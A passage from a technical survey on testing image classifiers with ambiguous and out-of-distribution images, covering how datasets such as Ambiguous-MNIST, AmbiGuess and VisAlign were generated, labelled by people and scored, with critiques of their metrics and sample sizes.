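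Adding a second score helped much more with far OOD images than with near ones, which resemble the training data. For the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, the best added score lowered the area from 0.368 to 0.313 on far images and from 0.203 to 0.196 on near ones. On ImageNet, the best reductions were from 0.098 to 0.077 on far images and from 0.241 to 0.226 on near ones. The far and near figures are not comparable with each other, because accepted OOD images count as errors, so the area depends on how many OOD images the tester includes.

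Part of the improvement is also guaranteed by definition. Li and colleagues prove that double scoring can never look worse than single scoring on their measures, since a system can always set one of the thresholds so low that it has no effect. They also choose the best thresholds using the test labels, which a deployed system does not have. In a fairer test, they chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 and then applied them to CIFAR-100 mixed with handwritten digits. Double scoring reached an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.9 for the OOD score alone and 24.4 for confidence alone. It would have reached 31.9 with the best thresholds for the new mixture, so choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered F1 by 5.9 points, about five times the 1.1 points gained by adding confidence to the OOD score.

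## How to make images that lie between two classes

Testing how a classifier handles ambiguous images like the sparrow on the handlebars requires hundreds of them, and ordinary test sets contain very few. Weiss and colleagues examined 300 uncertain MNIST digits and found that only 18 were plausibly ambiguous. Someone therefore has to make the images and record which classes each one could belong to.

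Most programs that generate test images are no use for making ambiguous ones. They start from an image with a known label and change it in ways that should leave the label correct, such as adding rain to a photograph of a road. An image that became ambiguous would count as a failed test.

Other programs search for the tested classifier's decision boundary. One is Mimicry, which Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues tried on five datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024). It generates an image of one class, finds which class the classifier ranks second, and mixes in features of that class until the classifier gives both nearly equal probability. Mixing seems to work better than random exploration. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco found that it exposed more classifier errors and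 produced more varied and more valid images. But Weißl and colleagues counted it in Mimicry's favour when human assessors still saw the original class, and an image like that reveals a flaw in the classifier without being ambiguous.

### Ambiguous-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues made their ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder network turns a code back into an image. Decoding a weighted sum of two digits' codes can produce an image that resembles both, but it can also produce a clear digit or a meaningless scribble, so the raw output needs sorting.

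Ambiguous-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, selected and labelled using an ensemble of ordinary MNIST classifiers. Junk images were filtered out based on how much the networks disagreed. Each remaining image received several labels drawn at random from the ensemble's softmax probabilities, so one picture might have some labels of 3 and some of 5. Each class was then balanced by softmax entropy to keep a wide spread from mild to strong ambiguity. Dirty-MNIST combines Ambiguous-MNIST with an equal number of ordinary digits.

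Weiss and colleagues object that this procedure is circular, because disagreement and entropy are also popular rejection scores. If the filter has already removed the images on which networks disagree most, a later test is likely to find low disagreement on ambiguous images. The theory of aleatoric uncertainty predicts this result, but the test can no longer confirm the theory. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the sorting networks and trained new ones, which also had high entropy on the ambiguous digits. The images are therefore unlikely to depend on quirks of particular networks, but the selection may still favor one kind of score.

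The objection matters because researchers still use the dataset. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call Dirty-MNIST the "primary community standard" for testing uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They test how well a network separates ordinary digits from ambiguous ones, and both from pictures of clothing. They measure the two kinds of uncertainty with softmax entropy and disagreement, the same quantities that Mukhoti and colleagues used to select the dataset's images.

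In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) checked whether people find a sample of Ambiguous-MNIST images ambiguous. They recruited 480 annotators to judge these images and a sample of ordinary MNIST digits. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each of the ten digits. The annotators agreed completely on 19.5% of the supposedly ambiguous images. The other 80.5% may not all be ambiguous, since annotators also disagreed at least slightly about 39.6% of the ordinary digits.

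People favoured a different digit from the original label for about 33% of the ambiguous images, compared with about 3% for ordinary MNIST. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a small group judging an image evenly balanced between 3 and 5 will often favour the digit that isn't the label. Pavlovic and colleagues also found 1,392 duplicates, which left 10,608 distinct images. That is far fewer than the 70,000 examples in the full set, probably because each picture appears with several labels.

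### How AmbiGuess works

Weiss and colleagues designed their own generator, AmbiGuess, to work without using any classifier or rejection score being tested. It also samples between two groups of latent codes, but first makes sure that no other group lies between them. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the line from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the 4s, and a point halfway along it would decode to a clear 4.

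1. AmbiGuess trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, using images of those two classes only.
2. It pushes the two classes apart. The developer chooses two round Gaussian clouds in a two-dimensional latent space, for example with centres at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a standard deviation of 1. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the codes of real images from points drawn from the clouds, while the encoder learns to fool it. After training, each class fills one cloud and the space between them is almost empty.
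3. It labels points in that space. For a point z, the discriminator's output for each class approximates how densely that class's cloud covers z. If both classes are equally common, the label of the decoded image x is P(c₁ | x) = p(z | c₁) / (p(z | c₁) + p(z | c₂)), and the second class gets the rest.
4. It divides a rectangle between the clouds into a grid and labels the centre of each cell. It drops the cells where one class is much more probable than the other.
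5. It favours cells where the picture changes quickly. In some parts of the latent space a small step alters the image visibly, and in others a large step changes almost nothing. AmbiGuess measures this by the size of the decoder's gradient at the centre of the cell, uses it as the cell's weight in a random draw, and then picks a random point inside the chosen cell.
6. It decodes the point, labels the image and discards it if the two probabilities are too far apart. Weiss and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 0.25 in the test set and 0.4 in the training set.

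They trained 20 autoencoders per pair of classes for variety and kept only those that passed two checks. The discriminator had to be close to guessing when it tried to tell real codes from drawn points, with an accuracy of 40% to 60%. It also had to give the correct class the higher probability for more than 90% of ordinary images.

If the discriminator reproduced the two example clouds exactly, the label formula would give the left-hand class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(6z₁)), where z₁ is the horizontal coordinate. This probability is 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.35 at z₁ = 0.1. The test-set filter would keep only a strip about 0.17 wide, although the centres are 6 apart. If the clouds had twice the standard deviation, the strip would be four times as wide.

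The exact probabilities therefore depend on the developer's choice as well as on the picture. *Mnist-Ambiguous* (Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, 2022), the card published with the digits, gives an example label of 0.54 for 0 and 0.46 for 5. That label describes a position between two clouds, and nobody has shown that 54% of people would see a 0.

Weiss and colleagues released ambiguous versions of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. Each version has 10,000 test images. Their paper reports 20,000 training images for each, but the dataset card for the ambiguous MNIST lists 10,000.

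The number of class pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. At 20 autoencoders per pair, ten classes need 900 autoencoders for their 45 pairs, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need almost ten million for their 499,500 pairs. Weiss and colleagues suggest covering only pairs that people could plausibly confuse, such as a pick-up truck and an SUV. This would need far fewer autoencoders, but they tested AmbiGuess only on simple greyscale images, for which these autoencoders are easy to train.

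### How well the AmbiGuess images work

Weiss and colleagues tested the images on four kinds of network, which they trained on both ordinary and ambiguous images so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. Networks trained only on ordinary images did much worse. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is the more probable class in the label. Top-2 accuracy is the share for which that class is among the network's first two choices. Top-pair accuracy is the share for which the first two choices are exactly the two classes in the label.

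| Test set | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess digits | 53% | 98% | 95% | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess clothing | 51% | 94% | 87% | 1.33 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | 72% | 91% | Not calculable | 0.88 |
| Ordinary MNIST | 97% | 99% | Not applicable | 0.15 |

For an image balanced between two classes, even a perfect network can do little better than guess which class has the slightly higher probability, so a tester should hope for a top-1 accuracy near 50%. The high top-pair accuracy means that the networks usually ranked the two intended classes highest. Weiss and colleagues could not calculate top-pair accuracy for Ambiguous-MNIST because 37% of its images are labeled with only one class.

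The comparison somewhat favors AmbiGuess. Mukhoti and colleagues deliberately kept a range from mild to strong ambiguity, while the AmbiGuess test set contains only near-even cases, so classifiers were bound to have lower top-1 accuracy on it. Higher entropy is also not always better. An even split between two classes has an entropy of one bit, so an average of 1.22 means some networks also assigned probability to other digits. The two deeper networks averaged 0.96 and 0.99, close to the ideal, and the two simpler ones averaged almost 1.5.

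A more serious limitation is that the networks learned from the same generator that made the test, which can be misleading. Pavlovic and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the generated labels of Ambiguous-MNIST. On the images that divided their annotators, its answers matched the generated labels 88% of the time. The same network trained on people's answers matched the generated labels only 57% to 59% of the time. A network can therefore learn a generator's labels very well even if people see something else.

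Weiss and colleagues left a human study to future work, but they looked through 300 randomly chosen images from each test set. In the better digits, the two shapes share strokes, as when an 8 also reads as a 3. They considered only a few digits bad. One was labelled as ambiguous between 0 and 1, but most people would see a plain 0 because the "1" is a barely visible tilted line inside it. Another, labelled as ambiguous between 1 and 4, showed neither digit clearly and might look invalid to some people.

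The clothing images have a further problem, since most pairs of garments have no realistic intermediate form. AmbiGuess usually overlays the two items, and sometimes one dominates, as in a picture that most people would call an ankle boot. The sets are still useful for comparing rejection scores, and Weiss and colleagues used them to compare 16. But a rejection score would be marked down for not flagging the plain 0, even though that image doesn't need to be flagged.

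### Morphing photographs

For photographs, researchers have turned to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5. This model follows a text prompt that another network has converted into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They gave it a weighted average of two embeddings:

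e(α) = (1 − α) · e("a duck") + α · e("a rabbit").

The model generates a duck at α = 0, a rabbit at α = 1 and hybrids in between. Hu and colleagues made ten images for each combination of five values of α, from 0.3 to 0.7, and six settings of how strongly the picture follows the prompt. Nineteen people saw each of the 300 images for half a second and then had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues also ran eight ImageNet classifiers on the same images, kept only the probabilities of the duck and rabbit classes, and rescaled them to sum to one.

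People's answers were evenly split at values of α between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on the setting. The classifiers' answers were evenly split at lower values, between 0.36 and 0.46, so they needed less rabbit in the mixture to answer "rabbit". The difference was smaller in a second series, from elephant to rabbit, where the even split ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 for people and from 0.44 to 0.53 for the classifiers. In both series the classifiers generally switched from one answer to the other more abruptly than people did. Neither people's nor classifiers' answers are reliably evenly split at α = 0.5, so α is a poor substitute for people's answers.

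Classifiers might also misclassify generated pictures for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion images differ from ImageNet photographs in ways that significantly lower accuracy. It therefore fits new text embeddings to the ImageNet images of each class, so that the generator imitates them more closely. Hu and colleagues instead ran a control with 120 images of unmixed ducks and rabbits from the same generator. Seven classifiers got all of them right and the eighth missed one, so a general failure to recognise generated animals cannot explain the shifted boundaries.

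An even split at some value of α does not prove that any single image is ambiguous. A mix of half plain ducks and half plain rabbits would give the same average as a full set of true hybrids. The forced choice also meant that people could not answer "both" or "neither". Rescaling hides the same information for the classifiers, since an image with a probability of 0.01 for duck and 0.01 for rabbit becomes 0.5 for each. Anyone making a test set from such a series should select individual images by people's answers. Hu and colleagues have about 19 answers per image, which is enough to do this, at least for the choice between duck and rabbit.

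### Steering images to a boundary and asking people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used classifiers to steer a diffusion model and then asked people what they saw. Their diffusion model had learned to draw MNIST digits. At each step of removing noise, they also nudged the picture in the direction that reduced a loss. In one version, the loss pushes a single classifier towards a probability of one half for each of two digits, such as 3 and 7. In the other, it pushes one classifier towards a confident "3" and a second towards a confident "7":

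loss = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' outputs, q₁ and q₂ are the targets, and the cross-entropy H measures the mismatch between them.

The fooling images of 2014 showed that classifiers alone are unreliable for deciding whether a picture is a digit at all. The diffusion model helps by keeping the picture close to real handwriting. As a second safeguard, Wei and colleagues asked people "Is this image a digit?" about almost 20,000 generated pictures and trained a network to predict the share who would answer yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers. The researchers used the network to steer the generator and to reject pictures if it predicted that fewer than half of people would say yes.

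Wei and colleagues built the variMNIST dataset by asking people to name the digits in 19,943 images. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had answers from 246 people, about six per image. They call an image a success if the two target digits together receive at least 80% of the answers and each receives at least 10%. If the two digits reach 80% but one gets less than 10%, the image is biased. All other images are failures.

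Successes and biased images together made up almost 80% of the set, but the success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, and below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The criterion is also lenient, since one answer out of six is 17% and a single accidental answer can therefore make a clear digit count as a success. Wei and colleagues extended the method to photographs in nine broad ImageNet classes, where they found it easier to make people disagree.

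The steering classifiers are surrogate models, which a tester uses to select or shape images for testing other models. The choice of surrogate affects how often people see the intended class. When Wei and colleagues steered images towards a digit, people chose that digit almost 60% of the time with the two best convolutional networks, but about 20% of the time with a simple logistic regression model.

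A classifier's uncertainty was also a poor guide to which images people disagreed about. For one of the convolutional networks, the rank correlation between the entropy of its output and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08 before it was retrained on those answers. Wei and colleagues had selected images that produced particular classifier outputs, which may have weakened the correlation. Even so, a tester with images like these could not have used that network to find the ambiguous ones.

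### A checklist for validating a generated set

1. Define ambiguity before generating any images, for example as at least 20% of people choosing the second class.
2. Collect enough answers to apply the definition. If 20% of people see the second class, six answers will miss it completely 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and 20 answers will miss it about 1% of the time. Require more than one vote for the second class, because people slip.
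3. Ask about each class separately, and let people answer "unsure" or reject every class. Include ordinary images to measure how often people disagree about clear ones.
4. Compare people's answers with the generator's labels, and use people's answers where the two differ.
5. Make clear images of both classes with the same generator. If classifiers struggle with these too, ambiguity is not the only source of difficulty.
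6. Do not select images with the rejection scores that the set will compare. If a classifier helped to steer or filter the images, name it and leave it out of the comparison, along with close relatives.
7. Remove duplicates before dividing the images into training and test sets. Report how many images remain for each pair of classes, since a few easy pairs, such as 1 and 7, may dominate.
8. State whether the tested classifiers trained on similar ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues recommend such training for studies of aleatoric uncertainty, because otherwise the images are unfamiliar as well as ambiguous.

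## How to collect ambiguous photographs and record what people see

Testers can generate ambiguous images on demand, but they have to search for ambiguous photographs because people usually take and publish pictures that show their subject clearly. Testers also need labels that record how people's answers varied for each picture, and those labels depend on the exact question people were asked.

### Where to find the photographs

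Videos are a good source of ambiguous images because, as Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, people choose a video for what it shows as a whole, so many of its single frames are blurred, partial or uninformative. Their dataset, SQUID-E, covers 20 kinds of event, such as weddings, protests and medical procedures, with 100 videos of each, mostly from YouTube. A program sampled 36 evenly spaced frames from each video, grouped them into six clusters by their features in a network trained on ImageNet, and kept the frame nearest the centre of each cluster. This gave 12,000 frames, and the six from each video usually look different. Each frame is labelled with the event in its video, so the tester knows the right answer even if the frame doesn't show it. Sanders and colleagues did not ask the videos' owners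 for permission, but other collectors may need to.

Very small pictures also divide people. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels. A modest number of answers about sharp photographs of distinct classes would have revealed little, because people make so few errors on them. CIFAR-10 also includes pictures near the boundaries between classes, which more careful curators would have dropped. Peterson and colleagues wanted the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, partly for training classifiers, but its answers can also serve as soft labels for testing. However, nobody chose the images for their ambiguity, and many are easy.

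The CATS4ML challenge asked contestants to find "unknown unknowns", images on which a model is confident and wrong (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*). Contestants searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs with mostly machine-made labels, and submitted photographs, each paired with a label such as "bird", "muffin", "nurse" or "funeral". A pair scored points if human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models. One photograph of ring-shaped bread could score twice, because the models missed the label "bagel" and accepted "doughnut".

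Ten people submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and distinct. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, called a pair clear if at least 66% of raters said that the label applied, or at least 66% said that it did not. Although the organisers wanted pictures that people could interpret reliably, 4,104 pairs (38.5%) were ambiguous by that rule. Looking for a model's mistakes is therefore a productive way to find ambiguous photographs, but a tester who wants only clear ones has to discard more than a third of the pairs collected. The 66% rule is also lenient, since a pair counts as clear even if 30% of raters disagree with the majority.

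### What to ask, and whether to offer "cannot tell"

Peterson and colleagues asked people to choose one of CIFAR-10's ten classes for each image and did not let them decline, so someone who saw only a grey smudge had to guess. If people guess evenly, the image appears ambiguous between ten classes, and if most of them guess "frog", it appears to be a fairly clear frog. As in the duck-and-rabbit study, people also could not answer "both", so the answers could divide evenly between the sparrow and the bicycle even if everyone saw both.

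CATS4ML asked about one label at a time and accepted "yes", "no" or "unsure". With this design, the sparrow picture would get "yes" for both labels, while a silhouette that might be a bird or a boat would get divided or unsure answers for both. The drawback is that the tester has to ask a separate question for every label.

For SQUID-E, people moved a slider between 0% and 100% to rate how likely it was that a frame came from a video of a given event. A rating of 50% meant that a similar event was equally likely. A slider rating gives more information per person than a vote, but a rating near zero can mean either that the frame clearly shows something else or that it shows nothing at all, because Sanders and colleagues marked down pilot raters who gave a completely black frame more than 5%.

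*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gave people a choice of ten mammals and an eleventh option, "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". This option covers a clear picture of a truck, a tiger too dark to make out and an animal that could be a tiger or a zebra. The instructions also told people to choose a mammal only if they were certain, so anyone unsure between two mammals was supposed to choose the eleventh option. This may help explain why answers were split between two or more animals on only 8.5% of the deliberately uncertain images. On the rest, any doubt was mostly between one animal and the eleventh option. A survey with separate options for "something else" and "cannot tell" would separate these cases.

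Raters sometimes disagree because they understand the labels or the task differently. Lee and colleagues note that a dictionary defines "automobile" loosely enough to include trucks, while CIFAR-10 treats the two as separate classes. Parrish and colleagues note that names vary by region, with "robin" in the United States and "redbreast" in Britain, and that raters differ in how they understand the task. A clear definition may remove this kind of doubt, but collecting more answers does not.

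### How many people to ask

If a share p of all possible raters would choose an option and n of them answer, the observed share will be within about

2 · √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1))

of p for 95% of images. Lee and colleagues used this formula to choose their number of raters. They wanted a margin of 5 percentage points and set p to 1/11, as if people chose evenly among the eleven options. The formula then requires 134 people per image.

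That choice of p makes the required number of people too small for the images that matter most. The margin is widest when p is one half, where 134 answers give a margin of 8.7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require 401 people. With 134 answers, the margin is 5 points or less only for options that fewer than about 9% or more than about 91% of people would choose.

| Dataset | Images that people judged | Answers per image | Way to express doubt | Margin at an even split |
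|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUID-E | 1,800 | 6 | Position of the slider | Not applicable to ratings |
| CATS4ML | 10,668 image-label pairs | 19, and 14 more for 8,326 pairs | "Unsure" | 24 points with 19 answers |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | About 51 | None | 14 points |
| VisAlign | 200 in the public test set | 134 | Combined eleventh option | 9 points |

The right number of answers per photograph depends on the use. Even 134 answers are barely enough to establish that a single photograph divides people evenly. In a comparison of two classifiers over thousands of photographs, the errors in individual labels largely average out, so the money is usually better spent on more photographs. With 401 answers per image, the answers in CIFAR-10H would have covered only about 1,275 images. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that six ratings are too few to show how opinion on a single frame is distributed.

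Large panels are rarely practical for specialist images. Lee and colleagues calculate that a chest X-ray dataset with 14 diseases would need at least 107 radiologists, and their formula underestimates the number needed for images on which opinion is evenly divided.

### Checking that people paid attention

Because testers are measuring disagreement, they can't simply remove people who disagree with the majority. To find careless participants, Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious image after every 20 ordinary ones. They had 2,571 participants classify 200 images each, and excluded 14 who got fewer than 75% of the obvious images right. Sanders and colleagues ran a pilot and looked for answers that broke the instructions, such as a low rating for a frame whose on-screen text named the event. They kept between ten and twenty careful raters per task.

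For VisAlign, each person saw 35 images, including distractors such as a cup or a truck, and Lee and colleagues rejected everyone who labeled a clear distractor as a mammal. This check catches people who click at random, but it misses anyone who chooses the eleventh option for every image. Adding obvious photographs of tigers and camels would catch them too.

Showing people the same images twice measures how consistent their judgements are. Five SQUID-E raters judged 60 frames each again after five months. The rank correlation between their old and new ratings averaged 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. Inconsistency within each rater could therefore explain much of the disagreement between raters. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from where people look, what they know and how they turn doubt into a number. For example, viewers who had followed the news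 would recognise a frame from a Japanese royal wedding.

VisAlign reports a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for repeated images and 0.80 between people. An agreement of 0.80 between people is high for images meant to be uncertain, which suggests that many were damaged either so lightly that nearly everyone recognised the animal or so badly that nearly everyone declined to answer.

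### How classifiers responded to frames and contest photographs

Sanders and colleagues trained a network on ordinary photographs of birthday parties, weddings, parades and protests. It classified 93% of similar photographs correctly, but only 61% of SQUID-E frames. Its accuracy rose with people's certainty, from 34% on frames where certainty was below 20% to 75% on frames where it was above 80%. CoFormer, an existing network that chooses among 504 verbs, named the event in 58% of parade and protest frames where people's certainty was above 80%, 23% where it was between 60% and 80%, and 2% where it was below 20%.

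Low accuracy on the worst frames is not a fault in itself, since nobody can name an event that a frame does not show. It is more useful to test whether a classifier's confidence falls as people become less certain. Sanders and colleagues measured the squared difference between classifier confidence and human certainty for several training methods. Among networks trained on ordinary photographs, focal loss, a training objective that reduces overconfidence, gave the lowest average squared difference, 0.11. It also gave the lowest calibration error, but that was still very high at 0.42.

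Parrish and colleagues ran six models on the 6,564 CATS4ML pairs that people found clear. At least one model was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710. Raters most often blamed visual similarity, as when a model labels a bat "bird". Contestants had picked the photographs because they expected models to fail, so these figures don't estimate ordinary error rates. All six models were variants of one design, so a newer design might not make the same mistakes.

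### VisAlign's eight categories

CIFAR-10H and SQUID-E contain few images on which a classifier should plainly abstain. Lee and colleagues designed VisAlign to cover the full range of good responses. Its ten classes are tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. They chose mammals because biologists define them precisely and most people can recognise them, and two zoologists checked the list. The public test set has 900 images in eight categories, with 100 in each of the first seven and 200 in the last. A second set of 900 images is private, and developers submit their models to be tested on it.

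| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must act | 1. Ordinary photographs | A zebra |
| Must act | 2. Unlikely backgrounds, generated with Stable Diffusion | A camel on an iceberg |
| Must act | 3. Photographs with noise computed to mislead a classifier | A zebra under faint noise |
| Must abstain | 4. Other animals, objects and textures | A truck |
| Must abstain | 5. Generated hybrid animals | An elephant's head on a zebra's body |
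| Must abstain | 6. Close relatives of the ten mammals | A donkey |
| Must abstain | 7. Drawings, sculptures and other depictions | A zebra printed on clothing |
| Uncertain | 8. Cropped or corrupted photographs | A zebra behind frosted-glass blur |

Category 8 uses cropping and 15 types of corruption, at intensities from 1 to 10. Only these images have labels from the survey. Lee and colleagues assigned the other 700 labels themselves after checking every image, because collecting 134 answers per image would have cost too much. Some of those labels are debatable. For a hybrid, VisAlign counts only abstention as correct, whereas Hu and colleagues treated their mixtures of duck and rabbit as ambiguous between the two classes.

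### A distance that often depends on one probability

To compare a prediction with people's answers, Lee and colleagues treat abstention as an eleventh class and use the Hellinger distance. Its standard form, for a label p and a prediction q, is

h = √(1 − Σ √(pₖqₖ)),

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Lee and colleagues argue that it takes every class into account. Their example has three classes, a label of (1, 0, 0) and two predictions, (0.3, 0, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). They state that the two predictions have different Hellinger distances from the label.

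In fact the distances are equal. When the label puts all its probability on one class, the other terms in the sum are zero and the formula reduces to √(1 − √q), where q is the probability the prediction gives that class. Since q is 0.3 for both predictions, both distances are 0.67. The logarithmic loss also depends only on q, which is partly why they reject it.

The paper gives a different formula, Σ |√pₖ − √qₖ| / √2. It gives the two predictions different distances, 0.91 and 1.15, but the second exceeds the stated upper limit of 1. With eleven classes, the distance can reach 2.94. The published results seem to use the standard form, because none exceeds 1. Some methods scored 1.00 on images where they should have abstained. The standard form gives that distance when a prediction assigns no probability to abstention, while the printed formula would give at least 1.41.

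For the 700 images with a single correct response, VisAlign's distance therefore depends only on the probability the classifier gives that response. A distance of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.83, and a distance of 0.8 to 0.13. For the uncertain images, it compares the classifier's probability for each option with the share of people who chose that option.

### Which abstention methods suit which images

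Lee and colleagues tested five networks: ViT, Swin Transformer, DenseNet, ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer. They combined each with seven abstention methods, or eight if the last two in the table below count separately. Each method produces a rejection score, which they converted into a probability of abstaining using a small extra dataset. They then rescaled the other ten probabilities so all eleven summed to one. The table shows each method's distance averaged over the five networks, and lower is better.

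| Method | Abstains more when | Must act | Must abstain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | The probabilities are evenly spread | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Adjusted softmax | The same, after temperature scaling and a small change to the image | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | Features are far from every class centre, allowing for each class's spread | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features are far from those of the closest training images | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
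| TAPUDD | Features are far from every cluster of training images | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| OpenMax | Features are far from the average for the class | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MC-Dropout | Average entropy is high over runs with randomly disabled units | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Deep ensemble | Average entropy is high over five networks | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Lee and colleagues' figures show that the softmax methods do better on images that call for an answer, and the distance-based methods (Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and TAPUDD) do better on images that call for abstention. They write the opposite in their discussion, where they seem to treat higher distances as better.

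The figures also show why both groups of images are needed. Adjusted softmax gave abstention almost no probability on any image, so it had the best result where the classifier should answer and the worst possible result where it should not. Nearest neighbours had the best average over the eight categories, 0.560, followed by the deep ensemble with 0.566. Some of the differences may come from how the scores were converted into probabilities, not from how well they separate the groups.

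Unlikely backgrounds caused more trouble than adversarial noise in all 40 combinations of network and method. The noise came from other classifiers, so it may have transferred poorly to the tested networks. The background images were generated and may have differed from photographs in other ways.

Lee and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million parameters each on only 1,250 photographs per mammal, some of which they held back for validation. Pre-training on ImageNet made a large difference to some of the networks. With softmax entropy, ViT's average distance fell from 0.63 to 0.32. Its distance fell from 0.79 to 0.21 on other animals, objects and textures, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 on hybrids. Some of the improvement on other animals, objects and textures may come from familiarity, because part of category 4 is from ImageNet. DenseNet got worse on average with pre-training, and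 its results varied widely between training runs.

### Why the reliability score is nearly always negative

VisAlign's second measure gives 1 point for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the same points from which Chow's threshold follows, but abstaining on a must-abstain image earns 1. The measure treats an uncertain image as must-act if more than half of the people recognised the original animal. Otherwise it treats the image as must-abstain, except that naming the original animal earns 0 instead of −c.

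Lee and colleagues set c to 0, 450 and 900. At c = 0, Swin Transformer with nearest neighbours had the best score in their main table, 526 points, but it also made 257 errors. At c = 450, its total is 526 − 450 × 257 = −115,124, and every other total in the table is also negative. Even a classifier that made two errors and handled the other 898 images perfectly would score 898 − 900 = −2. A positive total on 900 images therefore requires at most one error at c = 450 and none at c = 900.

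The methods also had no chance to adapt to the penalty for errors. Each made the same number of errors at both penalties, so none became more cautious when the penalty rose. By Chow's rule, a classifier facing a penalty of 450 should answer only when it is about 99.8% sure.

A more informative measure is the penalty per error that would bring a classifier's total to zero. It is about 2 points for Swin Transformer with nearest neighbours (526 points earned / 257 errors) and about 10 for the pre-trained ViT with nearest neighbours (639 / 66).

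A program that abstained on every image would score at least 400 whatever the value of c, because 400 images call for abstention. All 40 combinations scored lower than this at c = 450, and 32 scored lower even at c = 0, when errors carry no penalty. Lee and colleagues treat a total of zero or more as evidence of minimum reliability, but this program would pass that test without ever naming an animal. Anyone using the score should compare it with 400 and report how many must-act images the classifier answered.

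### Should a classifier match people's doubt or see better than they do?

Peterson and colleagues argue that people's answers should be the standard. A single label is the ideal target only if every other class has zero probability for that image. For other images, they consider the share of people who choose each class to be the best available estimate of its true probability.

Corrupted photographs are a difficult case for this argument because the tester knows what the original showed. If a classifier can still recognize the elephant in a picture that looks black to people, it seems unreasonable to penalize it for not sharing their doubt. Lee and colleagues reply that corruption eventually destroys every useful feature, and any answer after that point rests on noise. They accept that an experiment could demonstrate superhuman vision. For example, a machine could name an elephant in a dark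 room with 95% confidence when only one person in a hundred could do so, and someone could then turn up the light to check. But they say a single static image allows no such check. They see VisAlign as a first safety test, to be followed by separate tests of superhuman ability, much as drug trials check for toxicity before they measure benefit.

The reply is right about images with no information left, but a collection of images can show more than it implies. Lee and colleagues made the corrupted images from labelled originals, so they can use those labels to check whether a classifier is calibrated across the whole collection. If it is, its confidence is justified even when few people agree with its answers.

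VisAlign's two measures also treat superhuman vision differently. Suppose 10% of people recognise an elephant, 90% choose the eleventh option, and a classifier gives 95% to "elephant" and 5% to abstention. Its distance from people's answers is 0.69, worse than the 0.23 it would get by abstaining entirely. The reliability score gives it 0 points, which is neither a reward nor a penalty.

A network may be able to use clues that people miss. One trained on SQUID-E frames was right on 51% of the frames that people rated below 20%, compared with 25% for guessing among four events. However, the network had only those four events to choose from, while people had to consider anything a video might show.

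When a photograph's true content is known, as with corrupted originals or video frames, it is a better standard than people's answers for judging whether a classifier's confidence is justified. People's answers are more useful when nobody can recover the true content, or when a system hands doubtful cases to a person, who may be no better than the classifier at recognizing the object.

### Is a drawing of an elephant an elephant?

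VisAlign's category 7 draws partly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in an unfamiliar style, so "elephant" is the correct answer for a drawn elephant, but in VisAlign it is an error. A developer who improves a classifier on one test could make it worse on the other.

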